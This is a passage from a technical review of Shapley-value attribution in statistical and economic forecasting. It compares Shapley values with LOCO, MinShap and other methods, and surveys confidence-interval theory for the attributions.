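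$$\tfrac12(1.0-\phi_E)^2+\tfrac12(0.4-\phi_L)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_E+\phi_L=2.2 .$$

Squaring penalises one large gap more than two small ones with the same total, so splitting the 0.8-point interaction evenly gives the minimum, with values of 1.4 and 0.8.

This sum does not include actual inflation. If the payoff is a loss, the payoffs do depend on outcomes, but the squares still measure the distance between those payoffs and an additive formula, not an error relative to the data-generating process.

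The weights are also a choice. With four or more predictors, weighting all coalitions equally would generally give a different division, which would be the best fit under equal weights. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) call Shapley's weights "non-intuitive" in *Feature Importance*.

*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) traces the least-squares formulation to Charnes et al. (1988) and gives a statistical model that would justify it. The model treats each coalition's payoff as an independent, normally distributed measurement of the sum of its members' true values, with variance inversely proportional to the coalition's weight. Weighted least squares would then be optimal in the Gauss–Markov sense. But coalition payoffs are not independent measurements, because they all come from the same data and usually from the same fitted model. They also depart from an additive formula mainly because predictors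 overlap and interact, and these departures would remain in an infinite sample.

### Two copies of one series

Shapley values can mislead a forecaster who uses them to choose the best predictors. Suppose the payoff is $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, and the forecaster refits the model for each set of predictors. There are three predictors. Two are identical measures of labour-market slack, each of which gives an $R^2$ of 0.5 on its own. The third, an oil price, is independent of them and always adds 0.3.

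A slack measure adds 0.5 if it comes before its copy and nothing if it comes after. Each happens in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

| Predictor | $R^2$ alone | Shapley value | $R^2$ lost if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, first copy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Slack, second copy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Oil price | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

The oil price has the largest Shapley value, but a forecaster who could keep only one predictor should keep a slack measure. She could also drop either copy of that measure without making the forecast less accurate, although each copy's Shapley value is almost as large as the oil price's. Before the dataset included the second copy, slack had a Shapley value of 0.5 and the oil price had 0.3, so adding a series with no new information reversed the ranking.

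The additive formula with the smallest squared error also fits this game badly. It gives 0.25 for one slack measure alone, when the true payoff is 0.5, and 0.55 for one slack measure with the oil price, when the true payoff is 0.8. It is 0.25 too low for four of the six coalitions between the empty set and the full set.

### Removing one predictor at a time

The last column of the table is a version of LOCO, which stands for "leave one covariate out". Let $\mu(X)$ be the best possible forecast of $Y$ from all the predictors, and $\mu_{-j}(X)$ the best possible forecast without predictor $j$. LOCO is the increase in mean squared error from leaving $j$ out:

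$$\psi_{\text{loco}}(j)=E\bigl[(Y-\mu_{-j}(X))^2\bigr]-E\bigl[(Y-\mu(X))^2\bigr].$$

Dividing by the variance of $Y$ gives the fall in $R^2$. Unlike permutation importance and the PBSV, LOCO requires fitting a new model without the predictor, and the other predictors can compensate for its absence.

LOCO measures how much a predictor adds to a model that already contains all the others. Verdinelli and Wasserman point out that, if prediction error is the payoff, the Shapley value is a weighted average of this contribution and the predictor's contributions to all smaller models. They prefer LOCO because its meaning is clear. They ask, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?", whereas a LOCO value of 7.2 means that prediction error would rise by 7.2 without that predictor. LOCO also requires only one extra model per predictor, while Shapley values can require thousands.

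LOCO also has a problem with correlated predictors, because it shrinks as the correlation strengthens. In a linear model with two predictors, each with a variance of 1, LOCO equals $\beta_j^2(1-\rho^2)$, where $\beta_j$ is the coefficient and $\rho$ the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 81 per cent lower than it would be for independent predictors. In the slack example, it is zero for both copies, and a forecaster who dropped both for this reason would lose 0.5. Applying LOCO to the two copies as a group avoids this mistake.

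Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that Shapley values do not solve this problem either. Take a linear model with ten predictors, each with a variance of 1, and suppose that only the first has a coefficient other than zero, equal to 1. If the predictors are independent, both measures give the first predictor a value of 1. If all ten are identical, LOCO gives it 0 and the Shapley value is 0.1. Now suppose that the first coefficient is zero and the other nine are 1. With independent predictors, both measures correctly give the first one zero. With identical predictors LOCO is still zero, but the Shapley value is 8.1, a tenth of the explained variance of 81. (The paper's formula would give 100, which is more than all ten predictors explain together, but the corrected figure supports the same argument.)

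No data could show which of ten identical series has the coefficient, so the cases with identical predictors are less damaging than they seem. Verdinelli and Wasserman would rather leave the question open in such cases than report a small number. They propose three requirements of their own: importance should be zero exactly when the best forecast does not depend on the predictor, it should not depend on the predictor's correlation with the others, and in a linear model it should equal the squared coefficient. Shapley values generally violate all three.

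A version of LOCO that treats the predictor as independent of the others meets these requirements, but it requires evaluating the model on combinations of values that hardly ever occur. The marginal value function has the same weakness. Verdinelli and Wasserman therefore settle on dividing ordinary LOCO by the part of the predictor's variance that the other predictors don't explain. This recovers the squared coefficient in a linear model, but it is undefined when the predictor is an exact copy of another, and correlation can still distort it in nonlinear models.

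The estimate also depends on the fitting method. In a simulation with 21 correlated predictors, standard random forests understated this adjusted LOCO, and the bias grew as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and using the forest only for its residuals largely removed the bias.

### Are the requirements suitable for predictors?

In a cooperative game, any group of players might form, but a forecaster uses one model. Most of the smaller models that enter a Shapley value are poor ones that she would never use, and Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason why a variable's importance should depend on them.

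Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, favour Shapley values, but one of their examples supports this objection. A regression on three correlated predictors has an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.92, and dropping the third predictor leaves it at 0.92. The third predictor still gets a Shapley value of −0.14, because a regression on it alone, fitted to 50 observations, has an $R^2$ of −0.43, which is worse than always predicting zero. Given the correlations and coefficients that generated the data, this regression should explain about 19 per cent of the variance in a large sample. Using that figure instead of −0.43 would raise the third predictor's Shapley value to about +0.06, so the sign of the attribution depends on this one useless model.

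Kumar and colleagues question the linearity requirement because the sum of two games rarely means anything for a predictive model. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the requirement "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the others.

Kumar and colleagues also show how little Shapley values reveal about some nonlinear models. Suppose a model multiplies two independent predictors that both have a mean of zero. If their values are 0.5 and 4, the forecast is 2. Knowing only one of the values leaves the expected forecast at its average of zero, so each gets an equal attribution of 1. Values of 2 and 1 would get the same attributions. An equal split is a reasonable way to divide a joint effect, but it hides that 4 is much further from its predictor's average than 0.5 is.

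### Choosing which predictors to keep

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the axioms can work against a researcher who uses Shapley values to select predictors. In one of their examples, the payoff works like a shared taxi fare, which depends only on the passenger who travels furthest. If three predictors are worth 1, 3 and 6, and a set is worth as much as its best member, the third achieves the full payoff of 6 alone, but the Shapley values are 0.33, 1.33 and 4.33. These values would split a taxi fare sensibly, but they give credit to the first two predictors, which a forecaster doesn't need once the third is included.

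A redundant predictor can even rank first. Suppose that an outcome is the sum of two independent predictors, each with a variance of 1, and that a business survey measures this sum with an error whose variance is 0.5. The survey adds nothing once both predictors are known. With $R^2$ as the payoff, the survey's Shapley value is 0.38, compared with 0.31 for each of the two predictors. The survey is the best choice if the forecaster can use only one series, with an $R^2$ of 0.8. But if she can use two and follows the ranking, she picks the survey and one of the predictors and gets an $R^2$ of 0.83, while the two predictors together would have given her 1.

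Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, respond by replacing the average in Shapley's formula with the minimum, so a predictor counts as relevant only if it adds something in every order in which the predictors can be added. In their example, $X_1$ affects $X_2$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and only $X_3$ affects the outcome directly. Every step adds independent noise with a variance of 1. Measured by explained variance, the Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, although $X_1$ and $X_2$ add nothing once $X_3$ is known. The minimum contributions are 0, 0 and 1.

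The minimum identifies redundant predictors correctly under a condition that Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity, which requires that a predictor that adds nothing to some set of predictors also adds nothing to any larger set. The minimum is then zero exactly when LOCO is zero, so both methods aim to select the same predictors but estimate that set differently. In simulations with 20 predictors and 3,000 observations, MinShap's selections were more stable. Across four settings, the average overlap between the sets selected in different runs was 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap and 0.67 to 0.74 for LOCO. When Zheng and Raskutti repeated LOCO on random halves of the data and kept the predictors selected most often, its overlap rose to between 0.72 and 1.00, but it took much longer to run. The unemployment study had only about a quarter as many observations, and they were not independent.

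The minimum doesn't help with exact copies. Each slack measure adds nothing once the other is included, so MinShap would drop both and keep only the oil price. Null monotonicity also fails for the model that multiplies two predictors, at least when squared error measures accuracy. Neither predictor improves accuracy alone, so each has a minimum of zero, even though the forecast depends on both.

### Changing the scale of the payoff

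She keeps the additive formula but changes the scale of the payoffs. The method, sparse isotonic Shapley regression, looks for an increasing function $T$ that makes the transformed payoffs as additive as possible:

$$T\bigl(v(S)\bigr)\approx\sum_{j\in S}T(\beta_j),$$

where $\beta_j$ is the importance of predictor $j$. It also limits how many predictors can have an importance other than zero. She's simulations show that $R^2$ payoffs depart strongly from additivity when predictors are correlated, and also when many are irrelevant.

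One application of She's method explains a model of Boston house prices with two payoffs, the negative mean squared error and an exponential function of it. Under ordinary Shapley values, switching to the second payoff turned the distance to employment centres from a minor predictor into the leading one, and the values of several predictors became negative. She's values hardly changed. This stability follows from the method's design, because it uses only the order in which a payoff ranks the coalitions, and both payoffs rank them in the same order.

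She's main evidence that the new values are also more accurate comes from medical data on prostate cancer. Ordinary Shapley values give one predictor more than 10 per cent of the total importance, while the new method gives it almost none. She sides with the new method partly because the predictor's p-value in the full regression is 0.6. But that p-value tests whether the predictor adds anything to all the others, which is what LOCO measures. An ordinary Shapley value measures something different, so the p-value doesn't show that it is wrong.

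No increasing function $T$ can make the slack example additive. One copy has the same payoff as both copies together, so additivity would require $T(0.5) = 2T(0.5)$, which means $T(0.5) = 0$. But zero is also the value for no predictors, and an increasing function must give one copy a higher value than that.

### The case for sharing the credit

Verdinelli and Wasserman quote two papers that treat credit sharing as an advantage. Iooss and Prieur (2019) value Shapley effects because they divide the joint contribution of correlated inputs among the individual inputs. Williamson and Feng (2020) point out that earlier measures assign zero importance to two collinear variables even when each predicts the outcome, while the Shapley value assigns both the same positive amount. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept both descriptions but doubt that sharing credit solves the problem of correlation.

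Whether it does depends on the purpose. Suppose that a central bank buys the two identical slack measures from different suppliers and wants to pay each supplier according to its measure's contribution. LOCO would give both suppliers nothing, although the bank would lose 0.5 of $R^2$ without both measures. Crediting the measures in order of purchase would give the full 0.5 to whichever the bank bought first. The Shapley value gives each 0.25, so the total for labour-market slack is 0.5, which is more than the 0.3 for oil. Bell and colleagues have a similar aim when they divide a regression's out-of-sample $R^2$ among its predictors.

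Shapley values would also suit a forecaster whose data arrived in random order, with every order equally likely. A predictor's Shapley value would then be its expected contribution on arrival, which is the constant that predicts the actual contribution with the smallest expected squared error. Economic data, however, follow a release calendar, with business surveys usually published before industrial production and GDP later still. An economist measuring how much each release improves a forecast should use only that order. The calendar can also make a redundant predictor useful. In the MinShap chain, $X_1$ and $X_2$ matter a great deal until $X_3$ is published.

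### Past episodes instead of predictors

Shapley values are not the only way to divide a forecast into parts that sum exactly. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, write a forecast as a weighted sum of past outcomes. For ridge regression with data measured as deviations from their means, the forecast from current predictors $x$ is

$$\hat y=x^{\top}(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y=\sum_t w_t\,y_t .$$

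Here $X$ holds the past predictors, $y$ holds the past outcomes, and $\lambda$ sets the amount of shrinkage. Multiplying the first three factors gives each past period a weight $w_t$ that reflects how closely its conditions resemble today's.

In a hypothetical example, energy-price growth is the only predictor of inflation, and a regression on four past years, without shrinkage, has a slope of 0.7. Energy-price growth is now 3 points above its average, so forecast inflation is 2.1 points above average.

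| Past year | Energy-price growth, relative to average | Inflation, relative to average | Weight | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

With the four years as background data, the Shapley attribution assigns all 2.1 points to energy prices. The weights show that more than half of this comes from year 4, when energy prices also rose fast, and most of the rest from year 1, which the regression treats as the opposite of today. An economist who thinks year 4 was exceptional would find a reason to doubt the forecast in the weights, but not in the Shapley attribution.

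This approach suits macroeconomics, where datasets have many predictors but cover few periods, and economists know the history of each period. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues extend it to random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. A neural network with a linear final layer is equivalent to a ridge regression on the previous layer's outputs, so the same formula applies. But the weights are calculated with the earlier layers held fixed. Those layers also learned from past outcomes, so a weight doesn't show how the forecast would change if the episode had never happened.

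For US inflation in the third quarter of 2020, every model's forecast was below the actual 4.5 per cent, and some were as low as −5 per cent. The weights were heavily concentrated on the financial crisis, especially the last quarter of 2008, when oil prices also collapsed. In early 2021, a standard neural network, ridge regression and boosting relied on the years just before the pandemic and predicted inflation only slightly above 2 per cent. Kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear version of ridge regression, gave much more weight to 1974–1986. The weights make this disagreement easy to discuss, but they don't show which comparison is right. In 2022, several models gave a lot of weight to earlier periods of rising interest rates and predicted a sharp contraction that did not happen.

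### Linear and nonlinear parts

*LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) splits a forecast into a part from linear regressions and a part from trees. Its method is a form of gradient boosting. At each step, it fits a linear regression on one predictor and a small tree, then keeps whichever has the lower error on observations left out of that step. The forecast is the sum of the linear and tree steps, so the split is exact for the fitted model. The split is only a rough guide to which economic relationships are linear, because trees can also approximate a straight line.

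In forecasts of unemployment one quarter ahead from 2007 to 2019, LGB+ had a root mean squared error 33 per cent lower than an autoregression, while ordinary boosting's was 14 per cent lower. New claims for unemployment benefits affected the forecast through the linear part. Past unemployment affected it through both parts, which is consistent with how unemployment tends to rise quickly in recessions and fall slowly afterwards. A Shapley attribution for past unemployment would combine the two effects into one number.

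Goulet Coulombe also divides permutation importance into a linear part, a tree part and a cross-term. The cross-term arises because squaring the sum of two changes produces a product of the two. Shapley's formula would split the cross-term equally between the linear and tree parts, but he reports it separately, which shows whether the two parts respond to the same predictor in similar or opposite ways.

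From 2022 to early 2025, LGB+'s error in forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead was 39 per cent higher than the autoregression's. For industrial production, the linear contributions of some predictors made the forecasts worse. One of these predictors was the output of nondurable materials, which had usually fallen sharply before recessions and now signalled a recession that did not happen.

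## What would a confidence interval for a Shapley value have to cover, and does one exist?

A forecaster may want a Shapley value even though it is not optimal for any statistical purpose. She then needs to know how far the number her software reports could be from the one she wants. The simplest case is the linear model from the first section, where energy prices grew 8 per cent against an average of 3 and had a coefficient of 0.2, which gave them an attribution of 1.0. The formula is exact, so there is no simulation error, but the forecaster estimated both the coefficient and the average from past data.

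Suppose the coefficient has a standard error of 0.05 and the average has a standard error of 0.6. If the observations are independent, the standard error of the attribution is approximately

$$\sqrt{(8-3)^2\times 0.05^2+0.2^2\times 0.6^2}\approx 0.28 .$$

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. In a month when energy prices rise by 23 per cent, the attribution is 4.0 and the interval runs from about 2 to 6. The interval is four times as wide because any error in the coefficient is multiplied by the gap between growth and its average, which is 20 points instead of 5. Attributions are therefore least certain in extreme months, which are often the months policymakers ask about.

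### Four sources of error

For a flexible model, errors can come from four places:

| Source | What could have turned out differently | Does more computing remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The orders or coalitions the software draws, and the background observations if it uses only some of them | Yes |
| Seeds and tuning | The model's random starting values, resamples and settings | Mostly, by averaging over many runs |
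| Training sample | The outcomes and predictors in the months used to fit the model | No |
| Distribution of the predictors | The averages or conditional distributions used to fill in missing predictors | No |

Simulation error is the best understood of the four, and often the smallest. In their study of US unemployment, the Bank of England economists Buckmann and Joseph varied the number of coalitions that KernelSHAP draws. Fifty coalitions were enough for accurate attributions with gradient boosting, and 100 with support vector regression. Shrinking the background data caused visible errors only when they cut it to five points.

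An interval that covers only simulation error is too narrow for a claim about the economy. In the inflation example, energy prices have an attribution of 1.4 points, with a simulation standard error of 0.02 after 400 random orders. If seeds add an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the training sample adds one of 0.3, and the three errors are independent, the total standard error is 0.32 and a correct interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0. The simulation interval runs from 1.36 to 1.44 and would contain the target in only about 10 per cent of repeated samples. Drawing 10,000 orders instead of 400 would narrow the simulation interval further and reduce its coverage to 2 per cent.

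### What a change of seed does

Buckmann and Joseph ran their whole forecasting exercise ten times, changing only the random seed. The seed affected which settings the tuning procedure tried, which months entered each resample, and the starting point of some models. For each test month, they recorded the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten forecasts, in percentage points of unemployment.

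| Model | Average gap | Gap exceeded in one month in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Random forest | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Neural network | 0.27 | 0.50 |

The neural network's average forecast error was 0.59 points, so a gap of 0.27 between runs on identical data is large. If the ten forecasts in a month are roughly normally distributed, that gap corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09. Averaging ten runs would cut it to about 0.03.

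Attributions sum to the forecast minus the base value, so they must change when the forecast changes. They can also change by more than the forecast does, because a rise in one can offset a fall in another.

Buckmann and Joseph also plotted bands of 1.96 standard errors around each model's average error over the ten runs. Averaging more resampled copies of each model narrowed the bands for gradient boosting and the neural network. The bands cover only seed error, although they look like confidence intervals.

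### The fitted model or the best possible forecast?

Whether the training sample is a source of error depends on the estimand. If a central bank wants the Shapley values of its model as fitted, and holds the background data fixed, only simulation error remains. Different training data would have given different values, but that does not make the values for the fitted model wrong.

If the test observations are independent of each other and of the training data, a fixed model's average absolute attribution, a global score, is an ordinary sample mean, and the usual standard error gives its confidence interval. The interval measures how much the score would vary across new samples of observations with the same model.

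An economist who wants to know how inflation depends on labour-market tightness has a different estimand, the Shapley values of the true regression function, $\mu_0(x)=E[Y\mid X=x]$. Of all forecasts based on the predictors $X$, this function gives the one with the lowest expected squared error. Her fitted model only estimates that function, so the interval has to allow for errors in the fit.

Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, compared the two kinds of target on the records of 4,000 intensive-care patients. They fitted boosted trees and neural networks to predict deaths in hospital from 37 measurements, then ranked the measurements by importance. Agreement between the boosted-tree and neural-network rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means no relation, was 0.37 for average absolute SHAP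 values and 0.71 for their own measure, which estimates importance in the best possible forecast. Part of the difference may come from how the measures treat overlapping predictors. SHAP often gave very different scores to the minimum, mean and maximum of the same measurement, while Williamson and Feng's measure tended to divide the importance among them.

### Shares of R² in a linear regression

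Shapley values were first used in statistics to divide a regression's $R^2$ among its predictors, and this use was also among the first to get a large-sample theory. Researchers had previously relied on the bootstrap for confidence intervals, which repeats the whole calculation on many random resamples of the data. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) instead derived a formula for the interval in *Shapley value confidence intervals for attributing variance explained*.

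The estimand here is the Shapley value of each predictor when a coalition's payoff is its $R^2$ in an unlimited sample. This $R^2$ depends only on the correlations among the outcome and the predictors. Sample correlations are asymptotically normal, and the Shapley values are smooth functions of them, so the estimated Shapley values are asymptotically normal too. Their errors shrink at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as much data halves them.

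With a single predictor, the Shapley value is $R^2$ itself, and its variance is approximately

$$\frac{4\kappa R^2(1-R^2)^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ measures how heavy the tails of the data are. It equals 1 for normal data. With an $R^2$ of 0.5 and 400 observations, the standard error is 0.035. For a $t$ distribution with six degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme values, $\kappa$ is 2 and the standard error rises to 0.05.

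The theory assumes independent observations from an elliptical distribution (a family that includes the normal and the $t$) or from a somewhat broader class. In an elliptical distribution, the best forecast of one variable from the others is always linear, so the assumption excludes the nonlinear Phillips curves that lead economists to use machine learning. Fryer and colleagues describe a version without this assumption, but with ten predictors it would require estimating 330 more quantities.

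In their simulations, the formula could improve on bootstrap intervals with much less computing. They then applied it to Australian house prices in 2019 and 2020. The models for the two years had almost the same $R^2$, but the intervals showed significant differences in what individual predictors contributed.

### Importance in the best possible forecast

Williamson and Feng extended this to nonlinear models. In their game, a coalition's payoff is the accuracy of the best possible forecast using only its predictors, measured by $R^2$, the AUC or another score. Estimating the payoffs requires fitting a new model for each coalition and evaluating it on held-out observations.

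The errors of flexible models usually shrink more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, and part of the error is bias, because tuning reduces variance by allowing some bias. A score calculated from such a model can also be biased, and an interval around it would then be centred in the wrong place.

Accuracy scores avoid most of this bias because the best possible forecast maximises accuracy. Near this maximum, a small error in the forecasting function reduces $R^2$ only by an amount proportional to the error squared. If the function's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$ and becomes negligible next to the sampling error.

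Williamson and Feng could therefore prove that their estimates are asymptotically normal at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. Their variance formula also covers the simulation of coalitions. If the forecaster draws $\gamma$ coalitions for every observation, the large-sample variance of an estimate is

$$\frac1n\Bigl(V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{coalitions}}}{\gamma}\Bigr).$$

If both components equal 1, the sum in brackets is 1.5 with two coalitions per observation and 1.1 with ten, and it never falls below 1 however many are drawn. It is therefore enough to draw a number of coalitions proportional to the sample size. Many draws also repeat the same very small or very large coalitions, so the hospital study needed models for only 119 different coalitions.

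They tested the intervals on 1,000 artificial datasets at each of five sample sizes, from 500 to 4,000. Three of 200 predictors affected the outcome directly. Coverage rose to 95 per cent as the sample grew. The design was favourable, however, because the outcome was a sum of separate effects, which boosted trees with one split each are well suited to fit. By comparison, the study of India's Phillips curve had 93 quarters of data. In the hospital data, the intervals were wide even with 4,000 patients.

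The same paper was pessimistic about attributions for a single observation, for which valid inference appeared "difficult, if not impossible".

### Attributions at a single point

Such an interval can be constructed, but with a drawback. *Shapley Curves* (Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle, 2022) defines a predictor's Shapley curve as its attribution at every possible combination of predictor values. It uses the conditional value function and the true regression function, so a coalition's payoff is the expected outcome given the values of its predictors. A point on the curve corresponds to the attribution a policymaker sees for one forecast.

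Miftachov and colleagues estimate the curves with local linear regression, which fits a straight line to the observations nearest each point. One version fits a separate regression for every coalition of predictors. The other fits one regression on all the predictors, then averages over those outside the coalition. They prove that both are asymptotically normal with the same variance, but the single regression gives a larger bias because the amount of smoothing that suits all the predictors is too much for smaller coalitions. They expect the same problem in tree ensembles and neural networks, which also have settings that trade bias against variance.

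Both versions achieve the minimax rate, the fastest that any method can guarantee for functions of a given smoothness, but this rate is slow. For a function of $d$ predictors with two derivatives, the error at a point shrinks like $n^{-2/(4+d)}$. Halving the error takes eight times as much data with two predictors and 128 times as much with ten.

The normal approximation also works poorly in samples of ordinary size. The large-sample variance reflects only the error in the regression on all $d$ predictors, which has a weight of $1/d$ in the Shapley formula, because that error shrinks most slowly as the sample grows. In a real sample, the errors in the regressions on fewer predictors still matter. Miftachov and colleagues account for them with a wild bootstrap, which multiplies each residual by a random number, adds it back to the fitted value and re-estimates all the regressions. They prove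 that the method is consistent, report good coverage in simulations, and use it to put intervals around the attributions of car prices to the cars' characteristics.

The intervals apply to local linear regression and to the conditional value function, so a forecaster cannot use them for the marginal attributions of a boosted-tree model.

### Average absolute attributions

The most common global score in SHAP software is the average absolute attribution, because positive and negative attributions offset each other in a plain average. Under the conditional value function, every coalition's average payoff over the population equals the average forecast, so each predictor's attributions average to zero. Marginal attributions also average to zero if the explained observations serve as the background data, because swapping the explained and background observations turns each coalition into its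 complement, and the contributions cancel.

Taking absolute values or squares avoids the cancellation but makes the score sensitive to errors in the fit. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) provides intervals for both scores, where the target is defined by the marginal value function and the true regression function.

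The square is the easier case. Suppose that the true attribution is 1 in every month and the estimates are 10 per cent too high. The average squared attribution is then 1.21 instead of 1. Because an attribution does not maximise anything, there is no flat hilltop to protect the score from this error. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore add corrections. For a pair of observations, $(X,Y)$ to be explained and $(X',Y')$ as background, they calculate

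$$\hat\phi(X)^2+2\hat\phi(X)\bigl\{\hat\psi(X,X')-\hat\phi(X)\bigr\}+\hat\alpha(X')\bigl\{Y'-\hat\mu(X')\bigr\}$$

and average over all pairs. Here $\hat\phi$ is the estimated attribution curve, $\hat\psi(X,X')$ is the attribution with $X'$ as the single baseline, and $\hat\mu$ is the fitted regression. In the example, if $\hat\psi$ is right on average, the middle term is $2\times1.1\times(1-1.1)=-0.22$. The corrected score is 0.99, so an error of 0.21 has shrunk to 0.01 in absolute value. The last term uses the regression's own forecast errors, with weights $\hat\alpha$, to correct the mistakes that $\hat\psi$ takes over from $\hat\mu$.

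The corrections leave only squares and products of errors. If the attribution curve's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ and the products of the other errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the score is asymptotically normal at the rate $n^{-1/2}$.

The absolute value has a kink at zero, where it has no slope, so no correction of this kind exists there. The kink matters because many predictors have attributions of zero or close to it in some months. If a predictor's true attributions are all zero but the estimates have normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, its average absolute attribution is 0.08 instead of zero. Whitehouse and colleagues replace $|\phi|$ with a smooth function,

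$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|),$$

which is flat at zero and almost equal to $|\phi|$ further away. With $\beta=10$, an attribution of 0.5 stays at 0.5, while one of 0.1 becomes 0.076.

Removing this distortion in large samples requires $\beta$ to grow with the sample size, but a larger $\beta$ makes the curve sharper and the estimate more sensitive to errors. Their theorem requires $\beta$ to grow faster than $n^{1/4}$ if attributions do not concentrate near zero. The error of the attribution curve then has to shrink faster than $n^{-3/8}$, a stricter requirement than the $n^{-1/4}$ rate for squares.

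These rates are hard to reach with many predictors. For a regression function with two derivatives, the minimax rate is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only with three predictors or fewer, and faster than $n^{-3/8}$ only with one. A model with ten predictors can meet the conditions only if the true function is much smoother or has a simple structure, such as a sum of separate effects. The same limit applies to Williamson and Feng's theorem.

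The theorem also assumes that combining the known predictors of one observation with the unknown predictors of another rarely produces something far outside the data. Formally, the ratio

$$\omega_S(X)=\frac{p(X_S)\,p(X_{\bar S})}{p(X)},$$

which compares how common a combination would be if the two groups were independent with how common it really is, must have a finite moment slightly above the second. Whitehouse and colleagues call this a mild condition. For two jointly normal predictors, however, the moment of order $q$ is finite only if the correlation is below $1/q$ in absolute value, so the condition fails once the correlation reaches 0.5. Many pairs of economic series are more closely related than that. An exact identity among the predictors, such as an interest-rate spread and its two rates, also violates the theorem's assumptions.

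Their simulations measure the error of the estimated attribution curve in samples of 500 to 20,000 observations, but not the coverage of the intervals. They therefore provide no evidence on how large a sample the theory for the most popular SHAP score needs.

### Importance under the conditional value function

Gnasso published confidence intervals for a conditional version of the Shapley value in September 2026. The estimand measures how much each predictor contributes to the variation in a model's forecasts. The payoff of a coalition is minus the average squared gap between the model's forecast $f(X)$ and the expected forecast given only the coalition's predictors. If the forecast is a linear function of independent predictors that each have a variance of 1, a predictor's importance is its squared coefficient. The payoff does not depend on actual outcomes, so a predictor can be important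 by this measure even in a model that forecasts badly.

To fill in missing predictors, Gnasso estimates a copula, which describes how variables depend on each other separately from each variable's own distribution. He draws the missing values from it and averages the resulting forecasts. Squaring a gap that contains an average of 20 random draws overstates the payoff's size, by 0.05 if the draws have a variance of 1. He therefore splits the draws in half, calculates the gap from each half and multiplies the two gaps. The random errors in the halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

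The theorem gives asymptotic normality at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, provided that the observations are independent and that the errors in the copula and the model shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. With 500 observations of five independent normal predictors, the 95 per cent intervals had coverage of 91 to 96 per cent. Each figure comes from 100 simulated samples, so chance alone could explain the shortfall. Correlation between two of the predictors had a much larger effect:

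| Correlation | Coverage, predictor with coefficient 2 | Coverage, predictor with coefficient 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

When predictors had a correlation of 0.9, larger samples did not improve the coverage. The estimates were still consistent, but the standard errors were too small. Gnasso recommends treating such predictors as a group or bootstrapping the variance.

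Coverage also drops if the copula has the wrong form. In another simulation, two predictors moved together most closely when both were low, as economic series often do in recessions. A normal copula cannot reproduce this pattern, and coverage for the two predictors fell to 80 and 88 per cent.

One of Gnasso's simulations shows that the statistical significance of a Shapley value depends on the value function. Two predictors had a correlation of 0.8, and the model ignored the second. The confidence interval for the second predictor's Shapley value excluded zero in all 60 samples under the conditional value function, but in 5 per cent of them under the marginal one.

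### When the true importance is zero

Forecasters often want to test whether a predictor matters at all, but the usual theory fails when it doesn't. The variance formula for a single predictor's $R^2$ gives zero when the true $R^2$ is zero. The sample $R^2$ still varies, but it is never negative and it shrinks like $1/n$, so the normal approximation describes it badly.

The standard test divides the estimate by its estimated standard error. For normal data, if the predictor is useless, this ratio is approximately half the absolute value of a standard normal variable. It exceeds 1.96 only when the normal variable exceeds 3.92 in absolute value, so the test gives a false alarm in about 0.01 per cent of samples instead of the intended 5 per cent. It also misses many predictors that do matter.

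For a useless predictor, the data component of Williamson and Feng's variance is zero, so only the coalition component remains. That component shrinks as the forecaster draws more coalitions, and the test no longer controls its rate of false alarms.

They solve the problem by splitting the data. From one part, they estimate the score from guessing plus the predictor's importance. From the other, they estimate the score from guessing alone, which is 0.5 when the score is the AUC. Each estimate has its own sampling error, so the difference between the two has a positive variance even if the importance is zero. In their simulations, the test had the correct rate of false alarms, but its power was low for predictors that were related to the outcome only through other predictors.

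Whitehouse and colleagues set a minimum, chosen by the user, for the estimated variance. The interval is then too wide for predictors of little importance, but it still covers the true value at least as often as it should. With a minimum of 1 and 400 observations, for example, every 95 per cent interval extends at least about 0.1 on either side of the estimate. Gnasso notes that his normal approximation also fails at zero. In his simulations the test still gave false alarms in 5 per cent of 80 samples, but his theorem does not guarantee this rate.

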